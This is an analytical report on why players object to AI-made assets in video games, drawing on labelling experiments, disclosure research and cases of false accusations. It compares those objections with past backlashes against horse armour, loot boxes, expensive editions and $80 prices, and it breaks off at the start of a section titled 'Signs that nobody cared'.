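Suppose players with no prejudice about AI rate 50 levels 4 for fun and another 50 levels 2. They then guess that humans made 70% of the fun levels and 30% of the dull ones. The levels they credit to humans average 3.4, and the ones they credit to AI average 2.6. That 0.8-point gap is as large as the real one, although believing that AI made a level didn't lower anyone's enjoyment of it.

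Bazzaz and Cooper acknowledge that the causation could go in either direction. They also found that people with a better opinion of generative AI had more fun with the levels, which suggests that expectations matter. But participants gave that opinion after playing, so enjoying a few levels might have improved it.

A much larger set of judgments shows the same link between liking a picture and thinking a human made it. In 2024 the blog *Astral Codex Ten* showed its readers 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-made, and asked which ones a human had made. *Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) analysed the answers of 9,152 people who had also named a favourite. These people called their own favourite human-made 76.6% of the time, while other people called the same pictures human-made 54.6% of the time. The link was almost equally strong whether the favourite was AI-made or human-made, so people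 were not simply recognising good human art.

Among the readers who most disliked AI art, 47% chose an AI-made picture as their favourite, and 80% of those believed that a human had made it. These readers evidently did not object to how the picture looked. However, the blog's author had removed AI pictures with obvious defects, so they were choosing among some of the better ones.

Chen and colleagues found signs that people's beliefs about who made a picture affect how much they like it, and that how much they like it affects those beliefs. The link between liking a picture and thinking a person made it was strongest among people who disliked AI art, as one would expect if their beliefs affected their enjoyment. The link was about two thirds as strong among those who liked AI art most. They had less reason to mark a picture down for its origin, so they may have taken their enjoyment as a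 sign that a person had made it.

### Telling people that AI made it

Researchers can rule out the reverse explanation by choosing what to tell people about who made a work. Brian Porter and Edouard Machery did this in a 2024 poetry experiment, whose data Chen and colleagues reanalysed. The 696 participants read ten poems, five by well-known poets and five by ChatGPT. Porter and Machery randomly assigned each participant to be told that named poets had written the poems, that an AI program had, or nothing about who wrote them.

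Participants who were told that poets wrote the poems rated them 0.81 points higher on a seven-point scale than those who were told AI wrote them. Both groups read the same poems, so the information about the author caused the difference. Some of the difference may have come from the poets' fame, since the human label included a name.

Bad writing can't explain the lower ratings, because participants who weren't told who wrote the poems gave ChatGPT's an average of 5.30 and the poets' 4.18. These participants also rated poems they believed were human-written 0.89 points higher than those they believed were AI-written. A label can produce a gap about as large as the one between those guesses. It is therefore plausible that beliefs about who made the Mario levels also lowered players' enjoyment, but these results don't show by how much.

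Other experiments suggest the same thing. According to Chen and colleagues' review, AI labels lower people's opinion of paintings, music and news headlines. In one experiment, ratings fell even though participants said they couldn't tell the AI-made works from the human ones. In another, people lowered their rating of an image after learning that AI had made it.

There is less evidence about games, and AI labels don't always lower players' opinions. Bazzaz and Cooper describe a 2015 experiment by Alena Denisova and Paul Cairns, who told players that a game adapted its difficulty to them when it did not. The players reported more immersion and enjoyment. In another study, players preferred a teammate they presumed to be human to an identical one they knew was computer-controlled. People seem to welcome AI that adjusts a game for them, which fits Quantic Foundry's finding that respondents objected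 least to adaptive difficulty, but they seem to value AI less when it takes the place of a person.

Neither experiment involved AI-made art or voices. A direct test would give two groups of players the same game and tell only one group that AI had made the art. Bazzaz and Cooper recommend experiments that vary disclosure in this way.

The labelling experiments are strong evidence that players don't object only to quality. They don't show that quality is unimportant, because the researchers compared work of similar quality or left out the worst AI work. Studios sometimes release such work, and a loading screen with a six-fingered Santa can annoy people who have no view on AI. Better models would probably remove those complaints, but not the objection to how the assets were made.

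### The effort heuristic

One reason origin might matter is the effort heuristic, the habit of judging how good something is by how much work went into it. Justin Kruger and colleagues described it in 2004, after three experiments in which people tended to think more highly of poetry, paintings and armour they believed had taken longer to make. The same habit would lead players to rate a picture that a model made in seconds lower than an identical one that took an artist a week.

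The original findings have held up only partly. FORRT's *The effort heuristic*, an entry in a database of replications, lists a 2023 attempt to repeat two of the three experiments. The researchers confirmed the findings of one but not the other. When they repeated the unconfirmed one with a revised design, the result was mixed.

How people judge quality from effort also depends on what they believe about art. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, prompted some participants to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent, which changed what they concluded about quality from effort. This may help explain why players forgive some shortcuts, since a developer who builds endless levels from a few rules can look talented rather than lazy.

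Players in the Mario and Sokoban study defended procedural generation by pointing to the effort behind it. One wrote that it "took actual work by actual people", unlike generative AI. Another said that human-made work "almost shows more effort" and was therefore more enjoyable, even when its quality wasn't the highest. Such a player can sincerely say that AI art looks worse while reacting mostly to how it was made.

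If players care about effort, they should mind AI art less when a developer has spent months directing and correcting the model, and they should also look down on human art made in a hurry. If they want a person to have made the art, or object on behalf of artists, the extra months won't satisfy them.

Objections to AI are hard to separate from objections to low effort because AI usually does save effort. *Made in the Image of the Creator?* (2026) found that AI assistance made people's own creative work seem less authentic to them, but notes that they might have valued any work less if it had taken less effort. *Struggle Premium* (2026) examines whether visible signs of effort can make AI-made work seem more authentic. Earlier research it reviews suggests that explaining the steps and the human's role can reduce scepticism, although people still often find that AI work lacks a personal story.

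### Whether a studio should disclose

If people think less of a work when they know AI was used, a studio might prefer not to disclose it. Schilke and Reimann (2025) studied a similar choice in *The transparency dilemma*, using thirteen experiments on trust. More than 5,000 people took part, according to the University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*. The experiments' tasks ranged from communications and analysis to art, and the AI users included managers, professors, creative workers and investment funds.

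Participants consistently trusted people less if they disclosed using AI. Schilke and Reimann say this is because participants saw AI use as a less legitimate way of doing the job. Neither rewording the disclosure nor making it compulsory prevented the loss of trust. But in the University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less*, the researchers say their findings suggest that people lose even more trust if they keep quiet and someone exposes them later.

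Whether a studio does better to disclose its use of AI or stay silent therefore depends on how likely it is to be found out. Suppose, for illustration, that a studio loses 10 points of trust if it discloses and 20 if it is exposed. If the chance of exposure is 30%, a silent studio loses 6 points on average, which is better than disclosing. At 70% the average loss is 14, so disclosure is better. A famous studio has more reason to be open than an obscure one because far more people will examine its trailers, but it also has more to lose from the announcement itself, as Larian discovered.

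Valve requires studios to declare AI-made assets in games sold on Steam, so studios can choose whether to disclose AI use only when the results never reach players, as with reference images. The thirteen experiments suggest that players won't give a studio much credit for obeying that rule. How much trust the studio would lose is uncertain, because the experiments measured trust in people and organizations such as a professor or a fund, which is different from wanting to buy a game.

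A studio that discloses its use of AI still has to decide how much detail to give. Bazzaz and Cooper recommend explaining how and why the team used AI, and Stuff's *Are video game developers using AI?* (2026) argues that players deserve to know whether it replaced writers or voice actors. Schilke and Reimann's results give reason to doubt that careful wording will win back much trust, but detail can at least tell players how much AI a game uses, which the label alone does not. In their Steam study, Bazzaz and Cooper cite an analysis of 584 disclosures from games released in 2024. The disclosures ranged from a single vague phrase to a thoughtful explanation.

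### Human-made art that players took for AI

Players can suspect a studio of using AI even if it used none and said nothing about the subject. In April 2025 PlayStation's YouTube channel published a trailer for *Little Droid*, by the studio Stamina Zero. The Guardian's *A real issue* (2025) reports that commenters thought the game looked interesting but complained that AI art had "ruined" it. They meant the cover picture, but the developer Lana Ro said an artist the studio knew had made it.

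The case of *Crime Scene Cleaner* is less clear-cut. President Studio, a small Warsaw company, had sold more than a million copies on Steam when it released a large update in the spring of 2026. Several reviewers then accused it of using AI-made assets. Plagiarism Today's *Game Developer Falsely Accused of Using AI* (2026) reports that the studio denied using AI in development and said one of its own artists had made a prominent logo with an "AI feel". But the studio also buys ready-made assets from online stores, and it admitted that it could not be completely sure how they were made. It replaced some of the disputed assets, and most of the anger died down. The word "falsely" in the headline is therefore too strong, since some of the purchased assets may have been made with AI even if the logo was not.

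A few accusers can force a studio to respond. Spilled's *Indie RPG developers deny AI accusations* reports that the makers of *Shrine's Legacy* had to deny using AI after about 18 negative reviews, and that there were signs one person was behind the campaign. Journalists can make such accusations too. In December 2025 the developer and publisher of *Blue Prince* denied a claim in The Escapist that the game contained AI-made assets, according to Spilled's *Blue Prince developer Tonda Ros denies using any AI in the game*. In all these cases the public has to rely mainly on the developers' own statements.

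The *Astral Codex Ten* test shows why honest observers make such mistakes. Participants mistook 37% of the human-made pictures for AI-made ones and 42% of the AI-made pictures for human-made ones. Those who mainly looked for small errors, such as malformed hands, were right 62% of the time, compared with an average of 61%. Self-described art experts were right 67% of the time.

At that level of accuracy, many accusations will be false. Suppose a player judges one picture from each of 300 games, 100 of which use AI-made pictures. The player would correctly accuse 58 games and wrongly accuse 74, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong. The real proportion is probably lower, because the test left out AI pictures with obvious defects, which players often react to. But thousands of people look at a popular game's art, and almost any picture will look suspicious to some of them.

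Extra fingers are still useful evidence of AI use, but a general impression that something looks like AI is not. In the Mario and Sokoban study, one player saw an enemy placed right beside the starting point and concluded that no human could have made the level, while another concluded that a human had made it as a joke. Creative Bloq's *How should game developers respond to AI art accusations?* notes that people now mistake ordinary human imperfections for signs of AI. Bazzaz and Cooper warn of what economists call a lemons problem, in which buyers who can't tell good products from bad ones begin to distrust them all. Other people's use of AI then harms honest artists too.

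Some developers now publish videos of their artists drawing. A recording of the work in progress is much better evidence of how the art was made than the finished picture, but it takes time to produce and doesn't show how assets the studio bought from someone else were created.

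## Did players accept paid cosmetics, loot boxes and higher prices?

The claim that players are unusually resistant to AI-made assets assumes that they accepted paid extras and higher prices. Sales figures alone can't confirm this. A practice can become normal because players like it, they put up with it, or a minority spends so much that publishers can ignore everyone else.

### Horse armour, 2006

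On 3 April 2006 Bethesda started selling horse armour for $2.50 in *The Elder Scrolls IV: Oblivion*, a role-playing game that players had already bought. The armour was largely cosmetic. In *Company-sanctioned RMT hits single-player games*, published the same day, the game designer Raph Koster (2006) wrote that the response seemed mixed to negative, because players expected to pay repeatedly for minor additions. One commenter would have paid a nickel for some new textures, but not $2.50 for a single item. Others predicted that players would make better armour within a week and give it away. PC players were used to getting additions of this kind, known as mods, for free.

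Bruce Nesmith, one of the game's designers, recalled in VideoGamer's *Oblivion Horse Armour dev looks back on hated DLC* that Bethesda had meant the armour as a small, cheap test of downloadable extras. The backlash surprised both Bethesda and Microsoft. Speaking eighteen years later, Nesmith thought the armour had sold in the millions, though he no longer remembered the number. He summed up the studio's puzzlement as "you're all making fun of it and yet you buy it", but the buyers may not have been the people who made fun of it.

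Bethesda did not withdraw the armour. It later raised the price as a joke and sold armour for a mud crab in another game. But its executives did draw some lessons. PC Gamer's *Bethesda* reports that Pete Hines, then in charge of PR, said the price was only part of the reason for the anger, because buyers also need to feel they are getting their money's worth. According to PCGamesN, the director Todd Howard said that "people will buy anything", but that this was no reason to sell it to them.

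Newzoo's *The PC & Console Gaming Report 2026* (2026) estimates that in 2025 players spent $20.6 billion on microtransactions (small purchases inside a game) on PC, or 48% of PC game revenue, and $12.3 billion on consoles, or 27% of console game revenue. Newzoo later revised the PC figure to $20.3 billion, according to App2Top. These totals include items that affect play, so they don't show how much players spent on cosmetics.

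Spending on microtransactions doesn't always rise. In later Newzoo figures reported by gamedevreports, it grew by 9.1% on PC but fell by 4.6% on consoles, where *Fortnite* and Call of Duty earned less than in previous years.

Nesmith credits online games with making cosmetics acceptable, since other players can see what someone is wearing. He doubts that people would pay to look like the rapper Nicki Minaj in *Call of Duty* if they played alone. Many online games are also free to play, so costume sales fund the game, whereas *Oblivion*'s players had already paid for theirs when Bethesda offered them the armour. Buying things inside games is now common. VGC's *More than 60% of US game players only buy two games* cites a Comscore finding that 82% of American players had done so in the previous year.

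### *Star Wars Battlefront II*, 2017

Players had more success against the loot boxes in *Star Wars Battlefront II*, a full-price shooter from Electronic Arts (EA). Players could buy a currency called crystals and spend it on loot boxes, which included cards that made their characters stronger in battle. Critics also objected that people could pay extra to unlock the most popular characters.

Players with early access to *Star Wars Battlefront II* began protesting before its release, according to GBH (2017), a Boston public broadcaster. EA replied on Reddit that the long wait for characters was meant to give players "a sense of pride and accomplishment", a phrase players have quoted mockingly ever since. EA turned off all in-game purchases on 16 November 2017, the evening before the worldwide release, according to Huddleston (2017) in *‘Star Wars Battlefront II’ Developer Caves on In-Game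 Purchases Amid Gamer Outcry*.

Oskar Gabrielson, the head of the EA studio that made the game, acknowledged concerns about "unfair advantages" and apologised. In the same statement, quoted in Overclock3D's *EA has removed all in-game purchases from Star Wars*, he said that players would be able to buy crystals again once the studio had changed the game. Crystals went back on sale in the spring of 2018, but players could spend them only on cosmetics, so the protest had ended the sale of advantages in this game but not of all paid extras.

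It did not end the practice everywhere. EA kept selling random packs of footballers in its football games, where a better footballer affects play. PC Gamer's *Horse armor won* reports that the publisher of *Shadow of War* also retreated, removing paid loot boxes after about six months because of a considerable backlash.

### Why advantages met more resistance than costumes

On the day the horse armour came out in 2006, Koster had said the main difficulty was that one player's purchase could harm another. That can't happen in *Oblivion*, because nobody else appears in a player's game. But in *Pangya*, an online golf game, a player could pay to straighten a bad shot, which left the opponent worse off. Koster expected similar anger wherever people compared scores or rankings. Costumes avoid this problem because they don't change anyone's chances of winning.

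Players also tolerate paid advantages when they know the terms from the start. Koster cited the card game *Magic: The Gathering*, in which people have always paid for stronger or more varied cards. By contrast, buyers of a $60 *Star Wars* game had reason to expect an even contest.

People played *Shadow of War* mostly alone, so unfair competition is a poor explanation for the objections to it. Players more likely objected that a publisher selling shortcuts has a reason to make the game tedious without them. Several Assassin's Creed games have sold boosters that speed up a character's progress, and players can't tell whether the designers chose the slower pace to make the game better or to sell the boosters. Players have less reason to suspect this when a game sells cosmetics.

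Chance is a separate problem, and it affects cosmetic loot boxes too. Suppose a box costs $2 and has a 2% chance of containing the costume a player wants. Getting the costume takes 50 boxes on average, or $100, which few people would consider cheap if the developer sold the costume directly. After opening 50 boxes, 36% of players would still not have it.

Gambling regulators also took an interest in loot boxes. By 2019 Belgium and the Netherlands had acted against them under their gambling laws, while Britain acknowledged that its law did not let it treat them as games of chance. In 2022 the highest Dutch administrative court ruled in EA's favour over the packs in its football games.

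The European Commission reopened the debate over paid extras on 11 November 2026 by proposing a Digital Fairness Act. According to *EU Digital Fairness Act and Games* (Petrov, 2026), the act would stop games in the EU from selling loot boxes or paid advantages to players under 18, and would require them to show the price of their virtual currencies in real money. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text. The act's effect would depend heavily on how many games count as aimed at minors.

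*Digital Fairness Act* (Steininger, 2026) notes that the industry reacted fiercely because the proposal affects the core of the free-to-play business. Two trade bodies warned that it would mean "game over for the European games industry", according to *Unworkable, unjustified and disproportionate* (Mobilegamer.biz, 2026). The trade bodies have an interest in exaggerating, but their warning suggests that a lot of money still depends on these sales nine years after *Battlefront II*.

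### Pre-orders and expensive editions

Players on gaming forums have urged each other for years not to pre-order, because it means paying before reviews are out. The biggest publishers still sell many copies this way. Rockstar sold 32.5 million copies of *Grand Theft Auto VI* before its release on 19 November 2026, according to Rockstar Games' *Grand Theft Auto VI Shatters Entertainment Box Office Records with $3.79 Billion* (2026). Sony had already called it the most pre-ordered game in the history of the PlayStation Store. One game's record is not evidence of what share of players usually pre-order, and few other games have followed a thirteen-year wait.

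The game's more expensive edition caused a separate dispute. Young (2026) reported in June, in *GTA VI is officially $80*, that the standard edition cost $79.99 and a $99.99 Ultimate Edition had extra single-player content. This content included shops and side missions that other buyers would not get (McCrae, 2026, *GTA 6 exclusive single-player shops and side missions are locked*). One fan called that a "huge red flag". Another blamed players who had spent money in *Grand Theft Auto Online*, the previous game's online mode, for encouraging Rockstar to bring the practice to single-player.

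Many people still seem to have bought the Ultimate Edition. *‘Grand Theft Auto VI’ sets record with $3.79B in first-day retail sales* (Chapman and Landrum, 2026) reports that the research firm Sensor Tower estimated the game had brought in $2.36 billion from about 24.6 million copies. That is about $96 a copy, well above the $80 price of the cheaper edition. If everyone had paid US prices, four in five buyers would have chosen the $100 edition. The true share may be much lower, because local prices and taxes differ and Sensor Tower's total is well below Rockstar's own.

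Some buyers of expensive editions later regret the purchase. In June 2025, before the racing game *Sonic Racing: CrossWorlds* came out, Sega advertised that its Digital Deluxe Edition would include "all future paid downloadable content". In October 2026 Sega announced a second year of new tracks and characters for $40, with themes from *Final Fantasy VII*, Godzilla and others. People who had already paid $100 for the Deluxe Edition would have to pay extra for it.

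Some players were willing to pay for an expensive edition of Sonic Racing but were furious when they thought Sega had broken its promise, according to *Fans Accuse Sonic Racing* (Gach, 2026). One buyer wrote, "guess i learned my lesson," and users of the social network X attached a correction to Sega's advertising. Gach notes that such promises often cover only a game's first year, so some people may have expected nothing more, but Sega's wording had no such limit.

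### From $60 to $80

Big new games cost $60 in the United States for about fifteen years. Publishers began charging $70 in 2020, when new PlayStation and Xbox consoles came out, and many players complained. By July 2026, most new blockbusters cost $70, according to *Ubisoft Says Assassin’s Creed Black Flag Resynced Is The ‘Full, Complete Experience’* (Gach, 2026).

Raising prices again, to $80, has been harder. In June 2025 Microsoft announced that *The Outer Worlds 2*, a role-playing game, would cost $80. After protests, it cut the price to $70 the following month, well before the game came out. Microsoft cited market conditions, so it is unclear whether the complaints themselves or fears of weak sales led to the cut. Nintendo charged $80 for *Mario Kart World* that summer and did not lower the price.

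A publisher that raises a game's price from $70 to $80 earns more as long as fewer than one buyer in eight stays away, because seven sales at $80 bring in as much as eight at $70. In practice the limit is somewhat lower, because people who don't buy the game won't buy extras for it either. Buyers put off by the price of *The Outer Worlds 2* had plenty of rival games to choose from at $70, but nobody could get a new *Grand Theft Auto* for less.

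*Grand Theft Auto VI* shows that a publisher can charge $80 for an exceptionally popular game. Rockstar reported first-day retail sales of $3.79 billion, whereas *Grand Theft Auto V* took three days to reach $1 billion in 2013. Some people had feared a higher price, and Wood (2026), in *The official GTA 6 price isn't as bad as some expected*, called $80 expensive but "not as bad" as they had feared. Rumours of a higher price can make $80 seem moderate, although it is still $10 more than most blockbusters cost.

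The sales figures leave out people who couldn't pay. A few days after the release, for *Chatting With People In GTA Online About Why They’re Not Playing*, Zwiezen (2026) asked players of the old game why they hadn't moved to the new one. Many said they couldn't afford it yet. One had been waiting for years, thought the new game looked phenomenal and planned to buy it after the next payday. The price delayed this player's purchase, but the player wasn't boycotting the game. Zwiezen spoke to people in the old game, where those without the new one were most likely to be, so the conversations don't show how common such cases are.

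Players can also respond to high prices by buying later or choosing something cheaper. When Circana asked US consumers what they would do if costs rose, 38% said they would buy fewer full-price games at launch, and 34% said they would wait longer for a sale. Newzoo's figures for six Western countries suggest that some people already prefer cheaper games. Most of the growth in sales of paid games in 2025 came from games that had launched below $50, though more expensive games still brought in 79% of paid-game revenue on PlayStation and 76% on Xbox. Newzoo attributes the falling share of expensive games on consoles partly to a shortage of blockbusters, so the decline isn't simply a protest against prices.

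### The complaints continue

Paid extras still provoke bad reviews twenty years after the horse armour. In July 2026 Ubisoft released *Assassin's Creed Black Flag Resynced*, a remake of a pirate adventure, for $60. Its Steam page listed another $84.91 of extras on the first day. Many were costumes and ship decorations, but one $10 pack marked secret locations on the map. A reviewer complained of having to pay "to toggle some minimap icons" in a single-player game.

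The negative reviews lowered the game's recommendation rate, but 76% of reviews still recommended it. Ubisoft replied to one of the negative reviews that the standard edition was complete and that nobody needed the extras. The game had sold 2 million copies by then. Gach thought its extras were tame compared with those in some earlier Assassin's Creed games. Ubisoft had retreated a little, and players had become more used to being charged for extras.

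Three weeks later the studio The Coalition used the same weariness to promote *Gears of War: E-Day*, a shooter due in October. It promised no battle pass, a series of rewards that players unlock by playing, usually with the best ones reserved for those who pay. Companies had turned to battle passes in the late 2010s as an alternative to loot boxes, but players later complained about battle passes too. The Coalition joked that earning items would not give players a "sense of pride and accomplishment", EA's phrase from 2017.

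The promise was narrower than it sounded, because *Gears Of War* would still have a shop that took real money. Gach (2026) reports that players could earn almost every item without paying, but that there would be a weekly limit on the coins they got from matches. Such a limit can push impatient players towards the shop. Still, a studio would be unlikely to advertise having no battle pass if its customers had come to like battle passes.

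### Approving, tolerating and being outspent

Some players approve of paid cosmetics and happily buy costumes to show to friends, but many others only tolerate the way a game charges them. Bailey (2026), in *I should hate GTA 6's pre-order bonuses and Ultimate Edition add-ons*, disliked the bonuses on principle but was relieved that they seemed unlikely to spoil the game. One reviewer of *Black Flag Resynced* asked, "I mean, I bought it. Am I the stupid one for enabling this behavior?" Publishers' financial accounts don't distinguish this reviewer's purchase from an enthusiastic customer's.

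Other players refuse to pay but make little difference, because a small group buys so much. In a Circana survey from the third quarter of 2025, 4% of US players said they bought a new game more than once a month, 10% said they bought about one a month, and 63% said they bought two or fewer a year. Circana's Mat Piscatella concluded that "hyper enthusiast, price-insensitive players" were sustaining the market for games that aren't free.

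A rough calculation based on how often people in the survey said they buy games supports Piscatella. It assumes that the top 4% of players buy 18 games a year, the next 10% buy 12, the 22% who buy one every three months buy four, and the rest buy two, one or none, in line with their answers. On those assumptions, the top 14% buy about 59% of all games, and the 63% who buy least buy about 15%. The frequent buyers' share of full-price sales could be higher or lower, because the survey didn't cover how much people pay or separate blockbusters from cheap games.

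Spending is concentrated too. The top fifth of spenders account for nearly three quarters of all spending, according to Bain & Company's *Gaming's next winners will be built on player focus* (2026). If everyone else stopped paying, the industry could make up the loss by getting this fifth to spend about a third more. Most players could therefore dislike a practice without making it unprofitable.

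In GamesBeat's *Gaming’s affordability crisis and what GTA VI means for 2026* (2026), Piscatella said that Sony and Microsoft were focusing on high-income customers. Console sales had fallen immediately after each recent price rise, so prices do affect many buyers. But higher subscription fees brought in more money than the companies lost through cancellations.

Big spenders are not necessarily content. People who paid $100 for *Sonic Racing: CrossWorlds* led the protest against Sega, and Piscatella warned his online followers that they were probably in the small group of frequent buyers. Enthusiasts who argue about games are often the ones who keep buying them. Quantic Foundry's respondents overwhelmingly disliked generative AI, and most of them were enthusiasts of the same kind.

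### What became normal

| Practice | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Paid cosmetics | Normal, though players still complain about prices |
| $70 for a blockbuster | Normal |
| Pre-orders and more expensive editions | Normal, but players object to locked content and broken promises |
| Paid loot boxes that affect play | Withdrawn from *Battlefront II* and *Shadow of War*, still sold in some other games |
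| Loot boxes for minors | Under threat from the proposed EU law |
| $80 for a blockbuster | Successful for *Grand Theft Auto VI*, withdrawn for *The Outer Worlds 2* |
| Paid shortcuts and map markers | Still on sale, still attacked in reviews |

Players therefore did complain and then pay for cosmetics and $70 games, as is commonly believed, but companies withdrew some other practices. The protest over *Battlefront II* worked within days, faster than most of the campaigns against AI-made assets. As in the AI disputes, players were more likely to win when backing down cost the company relatively little. EA could replace paid advantages with costumes, and Microsoft could sell *The Outer Worlds 2* for $10 less. Cosmetics were harder to get rid of because many free games depend on selling them.

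## Why might AI-made assets anger players more than paid extras do?

In October 2026, *Battlefield 6* players objected to AI and paid extras in the same dispute, because they believed the game's publisher was selling them costumes made with AI.

### *Battlefield 6*

*Battlefield 6* is a military shooter from Electronic Arts (EA), developed in part by DICE, the studio behind *Star Wars Battlefront II*. The game's fifth season of new content began in mid-October with a battle pass that included some odd costumes. Gach (2026), in *Battlefield 6 Gets Slammed For More Slop Slipping Through*, describes a man with five pistols strapped to him and another with a patch reading "Secuty" directly above the words "security operator". Complaints on Reddit drew thousands of upvotes. One thread was titled "Charging players $$$ for AI generated content is peak disrespect".

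Nobody has confirmed that AI made the costumes. Gach doubted that a human artist would have released that patch by accident, except perhaps one with far too much work, and EA had laid off some of the game's developers earlier in the year. But players had reasons to suspect AI. The game had contained other cosmetics that looked AI-made, and EA had been slow to fix them. In *これAI？*, kurokami (2026) also recalls an earlier statement that nothing AI-generated would appear in the game.

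DICE replied on 16 October. *Battlefield 6 Season 5 Cosmetics With Five Pistols an "Intentional Creative Concept"* (Co, 2026) reports that the studio promised to correct the patch and admitted that such items fell below its standards, but said the five pistols were intentional. DICE also conceded that releasing a known error without saying so "erodes trust". Multiplayer.it's *Il team di Battlefield 6 risponde alle critiche* notes that the developers never said whether they had used AI. Calling the pistols intentional doesn't answer that, since a designer can ask an AI tool for five pistols.

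The complaints covered price, quality, AI and the studio's silence, so it is hard to tell which mattered most. Four imaginary cases help to separate them. In the first, a shooter sells a $20 costume made by a human artist. In the second, the studio charges the same for an identical costume made by AI. In the third, AI made a picture that everyone sees on the loading screen at no extra charge. In the fourth, AI wrote code that works well and that nobody sees. Players know in each case how the studio made the item. The six explanations below differ on which cases should make players angry.

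### Players can decline a costume

Publishers defend paid extras by saying they are optional, as Ubisoft did when it told a reviewer that nobody needed the extras in *Black Flag Resynced*. A player who thinks $20 is too much for a costume can skip it and play the same game, but someone who dislikes an AI-made loading screen has to put up with it or give up the game.

The history of paid extras gives this explanation some support. Players fought hardest against extras they could not ignore, such as the paid advantages in *Battlefront II*, which affected everyone in a match. AI-made assets can also make players doubt the rest of a game. One reviewer quoted by Bazzaz and Cooper asked, "What is the point in even engaging with this?"

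If choice were all that mattered, however, the AI-made costume would cause no more anger than the artist's, because players can decline either. Nobody had to buy the *Battlefield 6* pass, or the Call of Duty bundles in which players had found pictures they suspected were AI-made. Costumes in an online game appear on everyone's screen, whoever bought them, but this applies equally to costumes by human artists. Choice also fails to explain the anger over Larian's reference images, which players would never have seen. The explanation works best for voices and pictures in the main game.

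### Artists as the injured party

A high price hurts only the person who pays it, and that person has agreed to pay. Many critics think AI wrongs someone else, by taking jobs from artists and using their earlier work without permission. Bazzaz and Cooper quote a Steam reviewer of a $6 game who wrote, "If you can't pay artists you don't deserve my support." Others complained about "stolen" training data.

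The complaint about training data is partly about copyright and partly about consent. Copyright often belongs to the company that commissioned a picture, not to the artist who drew it, so a studio could train a model on its own old concept art without infringing copyright. The artists might still object that nobody had asked them. A reader of Quantic Foundry's survey post raised both objections, describing "moral issues" with models that learn from copyrighted work "without consent".

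Critics have objected to AI-generated voices even when the actors had agreed to the use of their voices, as Embark's actors and, reportedly, James Earl Jones had. A studio that licensed all its training data would satisfy people who object to copying, but not those who object to the loss of jobs.

Good evidence shows that people will give up something to punish unfairness towards a stranger. *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 1986) describes an experiment in which students could split $10 evenly with someone who had treated a third person fairly, or $12 evenly with someone who had not. About three quarters chose the $10, which cost them a dollar each. In a telephone survey, 69% of respondents said they would leave a convenient shop for another if it discriminated against its older workers, although people who say they will boycott a shop don't always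 do it. A player who refuses an enjoyable game for the sake of its artists is acting in much the same way.

The surveys also suggest that people more readily excuse a firm for saving on labour when business is poor. Kahneman and colleagues asked about a gardener who pays two workers $7 an hour and learns that others would do the job equally well for $6. When business was poor, 67% of respondents said it would be fair to replace the workers or bargain down their pay, compared with 25% when business was good. By that standard, players should be angriest with rich publishers and more forgiving of a solo developer who can't afford an artist. Some are, including the hobby artist who told Quantic Foundry that she would distrust a big studio more than a small one, but the reviewer of the $6 game made no such allowance.

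Players rarely object to AI-written code, which is a problem for this explanation. Programmers can lose work to AI too, and coding models learn from code that other people wrote. If players objected mainly on behalf of workers, they should object to unseen code almost as much as to an AI-made loading screen. The best reply is that many developers accept AI for code themselves, so players who take their side have less reason to protest. Players may also feel that a picture belongs to its artist more than code belongs to its programmer.

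### Who keeps the saving?

If AI makes assets cheaper, players might expect cheaper games. Another Quantic Foundry reader complained that companies cut costs by copying artists and then "sell their AI slop back to us, in a 70€ game". A similar complaint about the battle pass appeared in the *Battlefield 6* thread about "peak disrespect".

Kahneman and colleagues asked people about almost this situation. They telephoned randomly chosen residents of Toronto and Vancouver in 1984 and 1985, described something a firm had done, and asked whether it was acceptable or unfair. About a hundred people answered each of these questions:

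| What the firm did | Acceptable | Unfair |
|---|---|---|
| A factory saved $40 on each table and cut the $200 price by $20 | 79% | 21% |
| A factory saved $20 on each table and kept the price at $200 | 53% | 47% |
| A grocer paid 30 cents more for each lettuce and charged 30 cents more | 79% | 21% |
| A shop raised the price of snow shovels from $15 to $20 after a snowstorm | 18% | 82% |

They explained the answers with a principle they called dual entitlement. Customers feel entitled to the usual price, and they accept that the firm is entitled to its usual profit. Under this principle, the grocer may pass on a higher cost to protect that profit, but the shop may not raise its price just because people need shovels. A factory may keep a saving, even though it then earns more than before, because its customers pay no more than they did.

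A studio that makes a $20 costume more cheaply and still charges $20 is doing what the second table factory did. Judging by the 1986 answers, the public would be divided over this. The split was 53% to 47%, which is effectively a tie because the margin of error with only 100 respondents is about ten points either way. Almost half of all customers could still complain loudly, but the result is no reason to expect the intense hostility that many players show towards AI.

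Later research mostly supports this. According to a University of Kentucky article on the work of Allan Chen, who studies pricing, consumers accept firms keeping prices up when costs fall. But Chen, Bolton and colleagues (2020) found in *Dual Entitlement Revisited* that the practice seems less fair to people in collectivist cultures, which give more weight to the group's interests. Answers from two Canadian cities may therefore not hold everywhere that people buy games.

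An AI-made costume also differs from the table in ways that could make people angrier. The table was as good as before, but a player who thinks the AI costume looks worse gets less for the same $20. The factory saved money by using cheaper materials, while the studio saves it by doing without an artist. The answers about the gardener suggest people would judge that more harshly if the studio were doing well. Some publishers have also raised game prices from $70 to $80 while adopting tools that are supposed to reduce costs. Under the 1986 principle, a price increase is unfair if costs haven't risen, though publishers could answer that their other costs have.

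People may also judge an identical product differently because of how the firm made it. *Consumer Response to Versioning* examines firms that spend extra to produce a worse version of a product. Buyers expect better products to cost more to make, and when a firm breaks that expectation, they consider the product less fair and like it less, even if its features are the same. An AI-made costume breaks a related expectation, that someone put work into a $20 item. But the costume's maker spends less, while the firms in the paper spend extra, so the research supports only the broader claim that production methods affect how fair a product seems to buyers.

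The lack of a discount is also unlikely to explain so much anger, because the saving per buyer would be small. Suppose a $20 costume costs $10,000 to make with an artist or $1,000 with AI, and 50,000 people buy it. Using AI saves $9,000, or 18 cents per buyer. If the studio passed on all of it, the costume would sell for $19.82, and it is hard to imagine that satisfying anyone. Even the artist's version costs only 20 cents per buyer to make, so the price of a popular costume has little to do with its production cost. Players who object to paying $20 for AI work seem to care more about what they are paying for than about the missing discount. They may be willing to overpay for an artist's work, but not for a picture that took a few minutes to make.

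Free games that use AI get worse reviews than paid ones that do, which suggests that players object to more than studios keeping the money AI saves them. Some complaints about free games may still be about money, since many of these games sell things, but at least one reviewer rejected a free game on principle. When studios do charge for a game, keeping the savings can make players angrier.

### Signs that nobody cared

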